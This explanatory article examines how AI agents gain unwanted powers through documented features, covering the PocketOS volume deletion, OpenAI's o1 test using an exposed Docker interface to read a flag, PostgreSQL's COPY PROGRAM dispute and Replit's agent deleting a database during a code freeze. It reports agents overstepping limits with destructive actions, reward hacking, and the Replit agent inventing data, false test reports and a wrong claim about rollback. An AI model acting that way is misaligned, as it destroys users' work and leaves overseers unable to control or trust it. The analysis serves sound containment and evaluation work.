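# AI agents that gain unwanted capabilities through intended software features

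## Features, bugs, misconfigurations and permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. Given a request in ordinary language, it issues commands and reads the results until the task is done. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies, government testers and affected customers published cases in which an agent gained access or powers that nobody had meant it to have. Some of those agents did so through a software flaw. Others used a database command, an administrator interface or an automation hook that worked as designed. These latter cases are awkward for the people who contain and test agents, because the usual response to a security problem is to fix a flaw in the software, and there was none to fix.

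Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent mishaps, gives a small example. A user asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and usually some are on the programmer's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Git, the program that manages branches, lets anyone with the right permission use that command. The user may well have meant only the local copies.

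### Four situations and how to tell them apart

The branch deletion used a powerful feature, meaning a documented function that works as its makers intend and gives anyone permitted to use it wide control. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets software do something its makers meant to prevent. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask whether the maker would patch it. According to Microsoft's published criteria for Windows, its engineers decide this by asking whether a reported problem violates "the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature", and whether it is severe enough to justify an update. Under a similar checklist from the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a problem qualifies for CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, only if it breaks a security property that the software exists to enforce. An administrator who deletes a database breaks no such property.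 In a list of severity ratings, Microsoft states that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition".

The patch test is imperfect because a patch is good evidence of a flaw but not proof. Microsoft's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019) describes a report that did not show a vulnerability because its demonstration worked only with administrator rights. The company changed the code anyway because its engineers could not rule out an attack that worked without those rights.

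A misconfiguration is sound software set up in a way that lets a person or program reach a function that the operator, meaning whoever runs the software, never meant them to reach. The test is whether the operator would change a setting on finding out. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division briefly lost a cost-tracking service in one region. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem. It then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon has reason to prefer this account because Kiro is its own product. Still, both accounts could be true, since an agent can choose a drastic step and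 have permissions broad enough to carry it out.

The last test is whether anyone had told the agent not to take the action. A user can write a prohibition into a request, and a developer can write one into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any request. Usually no software enforces these prohibitions. If the user had a limit in mind but nobody stated it, as with the shared branches, the action is out of scope but breaks no explicit rule. Schneier made this distinction about a set of British cyber tests in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. In his reading, the agents had found loopholes in the rules but had not broken any.

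Security specialists had most of this scheme before agents existed. *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* (LeMay, Scarfone and Mell, 2012), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides weaknesses into software flaws, security configuration issues and feature misuse. It calls all three kinds "vulnerabilities", a broader use of the word than the patch test allows. It has no category for a disobeyed instruction, presumably because attackers don't act under their victims' instructions. When a setting controls the problem, the report counts it as a configuration issue if the setting affects only security, as with turning off a phishing filter. It counts the problem as feature misuse if removing the risk also removes a whole function, as when a mail program is set not to display HTML.

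### One deletion under several headings

The questions in these tests are for different people (the maker, the operator, whoever gave the instructions), so more than one test can be positive for the same event. For example, in April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which retells the account of the company's chief executive, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and the agent found one elsewhere in the company's files. The volume held production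 data, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, and Railway's programming interface executed it as it would have executed a request from a deployment script. The behaviour was also documented. When a user asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April 2026, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) with a line from the documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The deletion therefore counts as a feature under the patch test.

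It was also a misconfiguration. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it turned out to have authority over everything in the account. Railway offers narrower tokens, down to a single environment of a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the screen for creating them did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS would have changed that setting had it known. The two companies differ on how much blame belongs to the customer who made the token and how much to the provider who designed the screen.

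It is harder to say whether the agent broke an explicit rule. Cursor's standing instructions forbade destructive and irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, this rule did not cover deleting a cloud volume, which is not a Git command. But the deletion was also destructive and irreversible, so anyone who wrote the rule would have wanted it to apply.

Railway later recovered the data and then changed the function. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the programming interface would stay reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. Scripts with a valid token can still delete volumes, but the deletions no longer become permanent immediately. The change resembles a patch even though it left the permission alone, so asking only whether the maker altered the code is not enough to identify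 a bug. The closest thing to a bug in the episode was that the deletion also made the backups appear unavailable, which Railway fixed.

### Gaming a score and acting on a real system

Researchers had been collecting unexpected solutions by AI systems for years before agents had access to cloud accounts. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The DeepMind group had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, and based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised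 the bottom face and earned the reward without the harder task of picking up the block and stacking it.

The definition is vague at the edges because it depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna acknowledges this when introducing the list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and says she includes clear hacks but not merely poor solutions. A surprising solution can also be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and helped win the game. They say they know of no objective way to distinguish such moves from flipped blocks.

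If an agent flips a block in a simulator, it spoils a training run, and the designers can correct the reward and start again. If an agent on a real system deletes somebody's files or uses a colleague's credentials, restarting it does not undo the harm. Krakovna and colleagues note that people who write a task tend to assume that the agent cannot alter the task itself. That is true in a sealed simulator, but elsewhere the reward or the answer key sits on a computer that the agent may be able to reach. They add that designers seldom make such assumptions knowingly. Their example is a system for directing traffic, whose designers might assume that the road network's software has no security holes. A designer can just as easily assume that nobody will use the administrator interface.

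"Specification gaming" describes only some of the cases in which agents overstep. It fits an agent that gets the answer to a test in a way the test's designer did not intend. It does not fit the PocketOS agent's deletion of the volume, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent had no score to gain. "Unintended route" is a better name for the general case, in which an agent completes a task in a way the task's designer did not mean to allow. Even that name does not fit the PocketOS case, because the agent did not complete its task.

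### Least privilege

The standard advice about permissions is the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles and gives two reasons for it. Limiting a program's privileges limits the damage it can do through an accident or error. It also means that fewer programs hold any given privilege, so there are fewer to examine when something goes wrong with it.

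Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that access should be off by default, with a reason required for each grant. It explains why excess permission tends to go unnoticed. Users quickly report access that was wrongly refused because it blocks their work, but access that was wrongly granted doesn't disrupt anything until someone misuses it. The PocketOS token worked as expected for managing domains, and the fact that it could also delete production data came to light only when an agent used it to do so.

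The 1975 paper's definition of "unauthorized" also fits agents well. An act is unauthorized when it goes against the desire of the person who controls the information, whether or not the machine would have stopped it. The paper describes the biggest complication of shared computers as the possibility that the intruder is an otherwise legitimate user. An agent that uses a valid token to do something unwanted is one example.

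Least privilege requires someone to know the job in advance. For an ordinary phone app the developer does, since the app performs a fixed set of tasks and can ask for permissions to match. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's logged-in session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, those permissions are already wrong. A person or a program has to work out a new set from a sentence of English, while the agent has text from strangers in its working memory. Several groups have built permission systems that try to do this, but they make agents less convenient to use. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their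 principles "serve best as warnings", and that is probably the right way to read them for agents.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

Permissions that look modest can still cause problems when a program holds them on behalf of more than one party. The classic account is Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy recounts what he calls "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

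Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into something a machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information into. The company also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff had the compiler record statistics in a separate file, stored in the same system directory as the compiler. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

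Tymshare's billing records were also in that directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious repairs and finds a fault in each. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but customers had good reasons to send their output there. It could refuse to write into the system directory, but that directory did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people were entitled to put files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy says the code that wrote the output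 was correct until the staff added the licence, and that they could have foreseen the problem only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its licence, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between them, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would give it a ticket for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing records could not give the compiler a ticket for them.

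A confused deputy is a program led into using its own permissions by someone who lacks them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a modern version in which a company assistant with broad corporate credentials fetches a document for an employee who could not have opened it. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, no outsider steered the agent. Tymshare, PocketOS and Goel's example all involve ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program holds because of where it runs, whether or not its task requires them. The Tymshare compiler's licence was ambient, as are the passwords, network connections and file access that an agent gets when a developer starts it on an ordinary work machine.

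Goel writes an agent as a tuple *A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*), where *M* is the model, *T* its tools, *E* the environment it runs in and *P* the authority available to it. Risk arises when *P* exceeds what the task needs and the agent can use the excess through *T*. Goel assumes throughout that the underlying systems work as designed. He gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of four situations, first without safeguards and then with them. When reading and writing files would have been enough, the agent used the far more powerful command line in 40% of the unprotected runs. When its environment contained secrets, every unprotected run ended in unsafe behaviour. The runs show that an agent can go beyond its task without any flaw to exploit. However, the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the number of runs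 was small and Goel designed the situations to bring out these risks.

### Why a patch does not settle the matter

LeMay and colleagues describe software flaws as "purely negative" because patching them benefits everyone and removes nothing that users want. Features exist because people use them. They depend on what LeMay and colleagues call trust assumptions, which are beliefs about who will use a function and how. Anyone who violates these assumptions can use the function to cause harm, even though the code runs correctly. One of their examples is file transfer in messaging software, which people trust because the file seems to come from a friend. The only remedy they could list was to uninstall the program.

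Hardy describes the same difficulty from a programmer's perspective. Tymshare kept amending its rules about which programs could open which files. "Every time we added restrictions to these categories we broke other legitimate programs", he writes, and by his last count the rule needed fourteen ands and ors. Railway could not remove volume deletion from its API without breaking customers' scripts that delete old volumes. PostgreSQL's developers have rejected a vulnerability report about one of the database's administrator functions on similar grounds.

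According to LeMay and colleagues, an operator can either surround the feature with compensating controls or disable it where the risk outweighs the use. With agents, an operator can also withhold a function from one agent and leave it on for everyone else, but this shifts work from the maker to operators. A maker writes a patch once and every user can install it, but permissions are local, so each operator has to find the excess ones in each deployment, usually without a bulletin announcing that they exist. Makers can still help by reducing the harm a mistake causes, as Railway did with its 48-hour window.

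### Containment and evaluation

Containment means all the technical limits on what an agent can reach and change, including restricted credentials, network filters and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for the agent to work in. Its purpose is to keep damage within known bounds even when the agent does something nobody foresaw. If an agent gets out of its sandbox through an approved service, containment has failed as surely as if the agent had exploited a flaw, and the three tests only show who has to fix the problem.

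An instruction in the system prompt does not count as containment in this sense. Christodorescu and colleagues compare a model that enforces rules to a guard who turns away 99 of every 100 unauthorized requests, but an attacker needs only the one that gets through. They favour isolation and deterministic checks outside the model. Even good checks leave room for doubt because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it would require thinking of every threat, including those that use functions everyone considers useful.

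Evaluation also aims to find out what an agent can do and what it tends to do. Testers infer an ability from the result of a task, and the inference holds only if the agent had to use that ability. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a program and read a secret, and the agent reads it through an administrator interface that was left open. They learn that the agent notices and uses open interfaces, which may be more useful to know for whoever plans to deploy it, but they learn nothing about its skill at breaking into programs. It also matters whether a rule was stated or only assumed, because breaking an explicit prohibition is evidence about whether an agent follows instructions, while using a gap in the wording mainly shows that the instructions were incomplete.

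The two aims also conflict within a single test. Testers who want to see everything an agent can do give it extensive tools, long running times and sometimes an internet connection, all of which make it harder to contain.

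## The o1 test and an exposed Docker interface, 2024

The system card for OpenAI's o1 models, a safety report released with the models on 12 September 2024, describes how one model obtained the answer to a hacking exercise without doing the hacking (OpenAI, 2024). The exercise was broken, so nobody could have solved it as intended. OpenAI had mistakenly left the software that managed the test machines within the model's reach, and the model used it to get past its containment and obtain the answer in a single step.

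The model was a research version of o1-preview, the first of a series that OpenAI trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It lacked the additional safety training that the released model received.

### Hacking exercises and containers

The exercise was a capture-the-flag task, in which contestants exploit weaknesses in a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI used more than a hundred such tasks at high-school, college and professional level. It selected only tasks with a working environment and, outside the high-school set, only those that required an attack of at least two steps that nobody could copy from a textbook. The model had the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers. It could make 12 attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each.

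The target in this task was a container, a group of programs that runs with a restricted view of its machine. Linux hides the machine's other programs, files and networks from the container and limits its processor time and memory. However, all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. In a talk covered by The Stack in July 2026, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained that an attack on the kernel could therefore break through the isolation. He preferred small virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer in software and each have their own kernel.

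Docker is widely used software for running containers. A background program, the Docker daemon, runs on the host, the machine that holds the containers, and normally has full administrator rights over it. Administrators use the daemon's management interface to list containers, start new ones with chosen settings, or read a container's logs, which record its programs' output. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon and calls this "a direct consequence of some powerful Docker features". One such feature can give a container unrestricted access to the host's files, so anyone who can use the interface can take over the host without exploiting any flaw.

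By default, the Docker daemon accepts requests only from its host, and ordinary file permissions control who can send them. An administrator can also open the interface to a network. Docker warns that an unsecured connection may give remote users without special rights full control of the host. Blocking other machines with a firewall is not enough, because containers on the same host may still reach the interface.

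### What the model did

OpenAI designed the task to require the model to find and exploit a vulnerability in software running in the target container. A bug in the evaluation infrastructure kept that container from starting. When the model could not connect, it suspected a fault in the service that translates names into network addresses. It then scanned the network for the target and instead found the Docker management interface of the virtual machine that hosted the test.

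The model used the interface to list the containers, identify the broken one and briefly try to work out why it had not started. When it could not repair the container, it started a new copy with a startup setting changed to output the flag, then read the flag in the copy's logs.

OpenAI was responsible for both the bug that stopped the target from running and the separate misconfiguration that let the model reach the Docker interface. The interface itself worked as designed, so Docker's developers would have had nothing to patch. It exists to list containers, start them and show their logs, and an administrator who made the same requests would have got the same results. The model had ambient authority, meaning that its access came from its position on the network, although its task needed only a connection to one target. OpenAI could have kept the interface off the challenge network or required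 a certificate from every client, and its staff would still have been able to manage the containers.

OpenAI did not explain how the interface came to be exposed. Docker was already trying to end the riskiest form of exposure, in which the daemon accepts network requests without checking who sent them. By May 2024, Docker had listed these connections in *Deprecated Engine Features*, with removal planned for the next major version. According to Docker's current documentation, the daemon will not start with such a setting, so a later version would have prevented OpenAI's mistake if it was of this kind. As Railway did with its 48-hour window, Docker kept the powerful feature but made one dangerous use of it harder.

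### Routine administration and instrumental convergence

OpenAI called the behaviour "benign and within the range of systems administration and troubleshooting tasks" that it expects models to perform, and wrote in the same sentence that the example also "reflects key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

Most of the run can fairly be called troubleshooting. A technician who could not reach a server would also look around the network, list the containers and check why one was down. The last step was different, because a technician would have tried to get the exercise working again, while the model's new container served only to reveal the answer. A technician would also have had permission to use the interface. The model's use of it went beyond the limits OpenAI's testers had assumed, but OpenAI did not report any instruction forbidding it, so there is no sign that the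 model disobeyed a stated rule.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave an early statement of instrumental convergence, the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful for all of those goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives self-preservation and acquiring resources as examples. The thesis worries safety researchers because it implies that an agent with a harmless goal could still gather power.

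Access to the Docker host was a resource in this sense, since it would help with almost any task on that machine. Nobody had asked the model to get it, and the model used it to reach its assigned goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used a language model to score answers for unintended intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, "that were not explicitly requested, in service of achieving its assigned goal". The o1 test seems to meet this working definition, which can apply to a single run.

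Bostrom's thesis is about what agents with many different goals have in common, so one run with one goal cannot establish it. Philosophers also dispute the thesis. Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its own desires, but saw no reason to expect it to favour acquiring resources. The o1 run does not help settle this dispute, because it shows only that a model can gain a useful capability when its task is blocked and the capability is easy to reach.

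The description "power seeking" is harder to defend. In OpenAI's summary, the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. But in OpenAI's more detailed account, the model came across the interface while looking for the missing target, and it tried to repair the target before taking the shortcut. OpenAI reported no attempt to keep the access or use it for anything unrelated to the flag. The routine description is therefore closer to what the model did, but it omits that ordinary troubleshooting gave an agent control of the host's containers, which is the most important fact for anyone who runs such tests.

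### Reports of an escape

Many readers first learned of the case as an escape story, partly through OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer. On the day of the release, he posted that the model had found the target down and "then broke out of its host VM [virtual machine] to restart it". Tom's Guide reproduced the post in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test*, and ZME Science likewise reported that the system had broken out of its virtual machine. A 2025 research paper by Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, later stated that the model found the Docker service "on the real network outside any sandbox" and "had essentially escaped its testing environment".

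OpenAI's account does not support this. The interface belonged to the virtual machine that hosted the test, and the new container ran on that machine. OpenAI did not report that the model reached the physical computer underneath, the internet or any other company system. Williams-King and colleagues also wrote that the model had no issue with breaking the competition guidelines, but OpenAI mentions no guidelines in its account of the run.

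The escape story is still partly true. Container isolation should keep an agent on the container network from managing the host, and here it failed because of a setting, without anyone breaking the software.

OpenAI stated that the security of its evaluation infrastructure did not depend on the isolation between containers and host or on the virtual machine's boundary, and that the infrastructure "remained secure as it was designed to". It is sensible to assume that a container will fail, particularly when the program inside it is there to practise hacking. But OpenAI did not name the protections it did rely on, so outsiders cannot tell how well the rest of the company's network was protected from the model. Its assurance also covers only security, and the testers lost control of the exercise even if nothing outside it was ever at risk.

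### What the run measured

The run shows that the model could investigate a failed connection, but not whether it could find and exploit a vulnerability, which was the skill under test. OpenAI classed the run as "reward hacking", a term that overlaps heavily with specification gaming. The company saw more of this behaviour in the o1 models than in the earlier GPT-4o, and attributed the increase to the o1 models' better reasoning.

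Such runs matter more than their number suggests because OpenAI's published rates count a task as solved if any of the 12 attempts succeeds. If an unintended route worked in 5% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With the target down, the intended route could not succeed, so any flag had to come from an unintended one. OpenAI did not say whether it counted this flag, and whether it should have depends on what the score is for. One task among more than a hundred would hardly have changed the overall result, and OpenAI rated the models' cybersecurity risk as low.

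A test can still measure a model's skill when the model finds an unexpected solution. OpenAI reported in a footnote that most of the solutions its o1 models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one challenge, the organisers expected an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough. The model had still solved the challenge it was given, so its result is some evidence of its skill. In the Docker run, by contrast, the model never interacted with the software it was supposed to attack.

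Checking that the task could be solved just before the attempt would have prevented the run. OpenAI's selection rules already required a working environment, but a container that works when testers choose a task can fail by the time an attempt begins, so the check has to come before every attempt. A script can confirm that the target responds, run a known solution against it, and cancel the attempt if the solution doesn't retrieve the flag.

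Later results suggest that such checks would also keep more agents within scope. The security company Gray Swan tested the model Beam on tasks that it could complete either honestly or by crossing a declared line. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam never left the permitted scope in five episodes of a capture-the-flag exercise that it could solve within scope. When it could finish the exercise only by leaving scope, it did so in four of five episodes. The samples are small, but if solvability within scope made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 42 chance of all four departures falling in the second group. In its own 2026 tests, OpenAI also linked unsolvable tasks to agents probing their surroundings.

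A solvability check has limits. In another of Gray Swan's tests, Beam took a shortcut that would harm third parties in three of the five episodes where it had found a weak administrator password, even though it apparently had another way to finish. A check would also have left OpenAI's management interface open, and might have hidden the problem, since the model found the interface only because it was searching for a missing target. Testers who add a check still have to look for exposed interfaces themselves.

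In a second system card, published that December, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not seen the same reward hacking in its cybersecurity tests of the full o1 model. The model may have behaved better, or it may have had no broken target or open interface to use. OpenAI had updated its testing method and did not say whether it had fixed either fault. The update changed other results too. The final version of o1-preview had solved none of the college-level tasks in September, but in December OpenAI reported its score on them as 25%.

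## Database features: running programs in PostgreSQL and deleting data at Replit

Anyone who could reach the Docker interface in OpenAI's test could control the containers on its host machine. Databases can give their users similar power, although people who connect an agent to one tend to think of it as a store of records. PostgreSQL, one of the most widely used databases, can run other programs on the machine that hosts it. In 2019, security researchers and PostgreSQL's developers argued over whether this feature was a vulnerability. Their dispute helps explain what powers an agent gets with a database password.

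### The dispute over CVE-2019-9193

PostgreSQL's COPY command moves data between a table and a file. Version 9.3 added a variant, COPY PROGRAM, in which the server starts another program and exchanges data with it instead. An administrator might use this to decompress a large file as it loads. The program runs under the database server's operating system account, normally called "postgres". Only superusers, who bypass the database's permission checks, and members of a special role for running programs can use COPY PROGRAM.

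The security company Trustwave registered the function in the CVE catalogue. Its 2019 post, *Authenticated Arbitrary Command Execution on PostgreSQL 9.3*, now on LevelBlue's website, acknowledged that a user needed one of these permissions to begin with. The researchers objected to what they called "context escalation". Organisations control database accounts and operating-system accounts separately. A database administrator who makes a colleague a superuser may not realise that the colleague can now run programs on the machine, and the machine's administrator may never find out. The researchers compared COPY PROGRAM, which was on by default, with a similar function in Microsoft's SQL Server that Microsoft has switched off by default since the 2005 version.

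PostgreSQL's security team replied on 4 April 2019, three days after the CVE entry appeared. Its statement, *CVE-2019-9193* (2019), said that by design there is "no security boundary" between a superuser and the operating-system account that runs the server, and that COPY PROGRAM had only added a command within the existing boundaries. In *When a vulnerability is not a vulnerability*, the PostgreSQL developer Hagander added that superusers could already read and write any file open to the server's account, and could fairly easily use that access to run commands. Hagander compared the complaint to objecting that root, the all-powerful account on a Unix system, can run commands as root.

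The researchers assumed that no database account, whatever its privileges, should be able to act outside the database. PostgreSQL's developers instead place one security boundary between ordinary users and superusers, to keep ordinary users from gaining superuser rights, and another between the server's operating system account and root. PostgreSQL will not run as root, so a superuser gets only the server account's permissions on the machine. On this view, removing COPY PROGRAM would have deprived administrators of a convenient tool without taking any real power from superusers.

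An intended function can still be a security hole. In a comment under Hagander's post, Cassondra Foesch pointed to a function in WMF, an old Windows image format, that Microsoft removed even though it was documented and worked as designed. Hagander replied that nobody removes root from Linux. His answer works because COPY PROGRAM requires a permission that an administrator has to grant, whereas the WMF function let a stranger's picture run code on the computer of whoever opened it.

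On 9 April the researchers applied to retract the CVE entry. They accepted that the function was not a bug, but still said it adds risk to many PostgreSQL installations. Hagander had already acknowledged that a "non-trivial number" of installations were vulnerable because they gave superuser rights to users who should not have them. Both sides had attributed the risk to a misconfiguration, and the remedy is to take those rights away.

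They still differed over the default setting. Switching a function off by default protects against carelessness, because someone has to turn it on deliberately before anyone can use it. It is weak protection against a SQL Server administrator, who can switch Microsoft's function back on, as could an agent with an administrator's account.

The CVE entry is still in the catalogue, and GCVE's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) marks it "Disputed". In *BUG #15731*, Rajwade reported the entry to PostgreSQL's developers because a commercial scanner had scored its severity at 9.8 out of 10. No patch was coming, and installing a newer version would not have changed who held superuser rights at a user's company.

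PostgreSQL's developers had not made their position easy to find. In *CVE-2019-9193 about COPY FROM/TO PROGRAM*, Lane and Katz discussed how the project should respond. Lane, a leading PostgreSQL developer, said the manual contained "plenty of scattered warnings about unsafe things", but he could not remember a specific statement of the security model. If he could not say where to find one, a developer setting up an agent could easily miss it.

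### Roles, languages and extensions

PostgreSQL offers several ways to give a user one powerful function without a superuser account. Paquier (2018), in *Postgres 11 highlight*, described the roles that version 11 added for functions previously limited to superusers. One role lets a user run programs on the server, another lets a user read the server's files, and a third lets a user write them. An administrator can grant any of these roles to an ordinary account.

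These roles separate the permissions, but they don't stop a hostile user from gaining more. The *Predefined Roles* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual warns that all three "could be used to gain superuser-level access". Their holders bypass the database's permission checks when they access files directly. The developers intended the roles for trusted people who don't need a full superuser account. The roles' main benefit is that an administrator has to explicitly grant the power to run programs and can later check who has it.

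Other roles in the same chapter suit an agent better. One lets its holder read every table without changing anything. Its holder is still subject to row-level security, which restricts the rows each user can see so that, for example, a customer sees only their own orders. Another role gives access to the statistics that administrators use to monitor the server. An agent that writes sales reports or looks for slow queries could do much of its work with one of these roles.

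PostgreSQL also lets users write functions that the server stores and runs. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* explains that these functions run inside the server process, with the permissions of its operating-system account. A function written in a language that allows unchecked access to memory can get around any access control in the database. PostgreSQL calls such languages "untrusted" and lets only superusers write functions in them. Lane thought a boundary between superusers and the server's account was impractical because PostgreSQL could hardly maintain it while offering untrusted languages.

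A trusted language lacks the dangerous operations. PostgreSQL's *Trusted and Untrusted PL/Perl* describes a trusted version of Perl that cannot open files or load external modules, so an administrator can let any database user write functions in it. The term "trusted" is confusing because it means that administrators can give the language to people they do not trust. The protection relies on a Perl module, which PostgreSQL's developers warn may not be adequate for this purpose.

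PostgreSQL also applies the word "trusted" to extensions, which are packages of additional functions and data types. Installing an extension runs a script, and many extensions require a superuser to install them. Any user with permission to create objects in a database can install a trusted extension there. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE EXTENSION*, that user owns the extension and can remove it, but a superuser account normally owns the functions and other objects inside it, so the user cannot rewrite them.

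A trusted extension lets a user make a specific change that requires high privileges without giving the user those privileges. Its safety depends on the extension's script, because a malicious user can exploit a carelessly written one to become a superuser. That would be a vulnerability in the extension, whereas a superuser's ability to run programs is a feature of the database.

### What an agent gets with a top-level account

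Suppose a developer wants an agent to answer questions about sales. The developer doesn't give it a command line but connects it to PostgreSQL as a superuser, perhaps because that account was already set up. The agent can now run programs on the database server through its queries. If the database is on another machine, those programs run outside the agent's sandbox and can use the files and network connections available to the account PostgreSQL runs under.

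LevelBlue's researchers found that the account PostgreSQL ran under had few privileges on Windows and Linux, but on a Mac it was the account of the person who had installed PostgreSQL, usually an administrator. Trying out an agent against a database on a personal laptop may therefore expose more than doing so on a company server.

Hagander's advice for ordinary applications also works for agents. He recommended that operators immediately fix any application that uses a superuser account and prevent superusers from logging in remotely. An agent can have its own database account that can access only the tables and operations its task requires. If the task needs a superuser, the operator has to include the database server in the containment plan and restrict what that machine can reach.

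Superuser rights also make flaws in connected applications more serious. LevelBlue's researchers noted that an attacker might reach COPY PROGRAM through SQL injection, a vulnerability in which an application includes untrusted text in a database command. If the application connects as a superuser, an attacker who exploits the flaw before developers patch it may gain control of the server as well as the data.

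Managed database services prevent database administrators from controlling the underlying server, a restriction that PostgreSQL's developers chose not to impose. These services host many customers' databases on machines that the provider controls, so they cannot let a customer run arbitrary programs there. Amazon's RDS and Google's Cloud SQL do not give customers true superuser accounts. A customer's most privileged account can create users and install approved extensions, but it cannot run programs on the server or write functions in untrusted languages.

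In another comment under Hagander's post, Chris Travers argued that closing every such route would turn PostgreSQL into something other than "an extensible development platform". Managed services have given up some of that extensibility, though many applications never use the missing functions. The arrangement keeps an agent from controlling the server but does little to protect the data, because a customer's highest account can still delete it.

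### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin's agent did damage without needing control of a server. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was using Replit to make an app around a database of business contacts. Replit's AI agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions, and Lemkin wrote no code himself. At first he was delighted with the results.

According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the user's mood changed on 18 July, when he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports. He then found that it had deleted the database, even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. SaaStr counted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles in the database.

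According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked, run commands without authorisation and violated instructions to wait for human approval. Fortune (2025) quoted it as writing, "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

The agent's statements are poor evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. Its reference to "months of work" is also doubtful, since SaaStr dates the deletion to the ninth day of building the app. However, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the deletion happened.

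The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the function anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr called the agent's answer a lie, but also reported that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so it may simply have generated a wrong answer. Even so, a user might have believed the answer and lost the data permanently by giving up or building over what remained.

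SaaStr reports that Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and connects them with the freeze. The Register quotes him mentioning eleven such warnings in a video about the agent's errors, which included filling a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it is not certain which behaviour he meant them to stop. It is clear, though, that he had imposed a freeze. He tried to impose another on 20 July, and wrote that the agent violated it within seconds.

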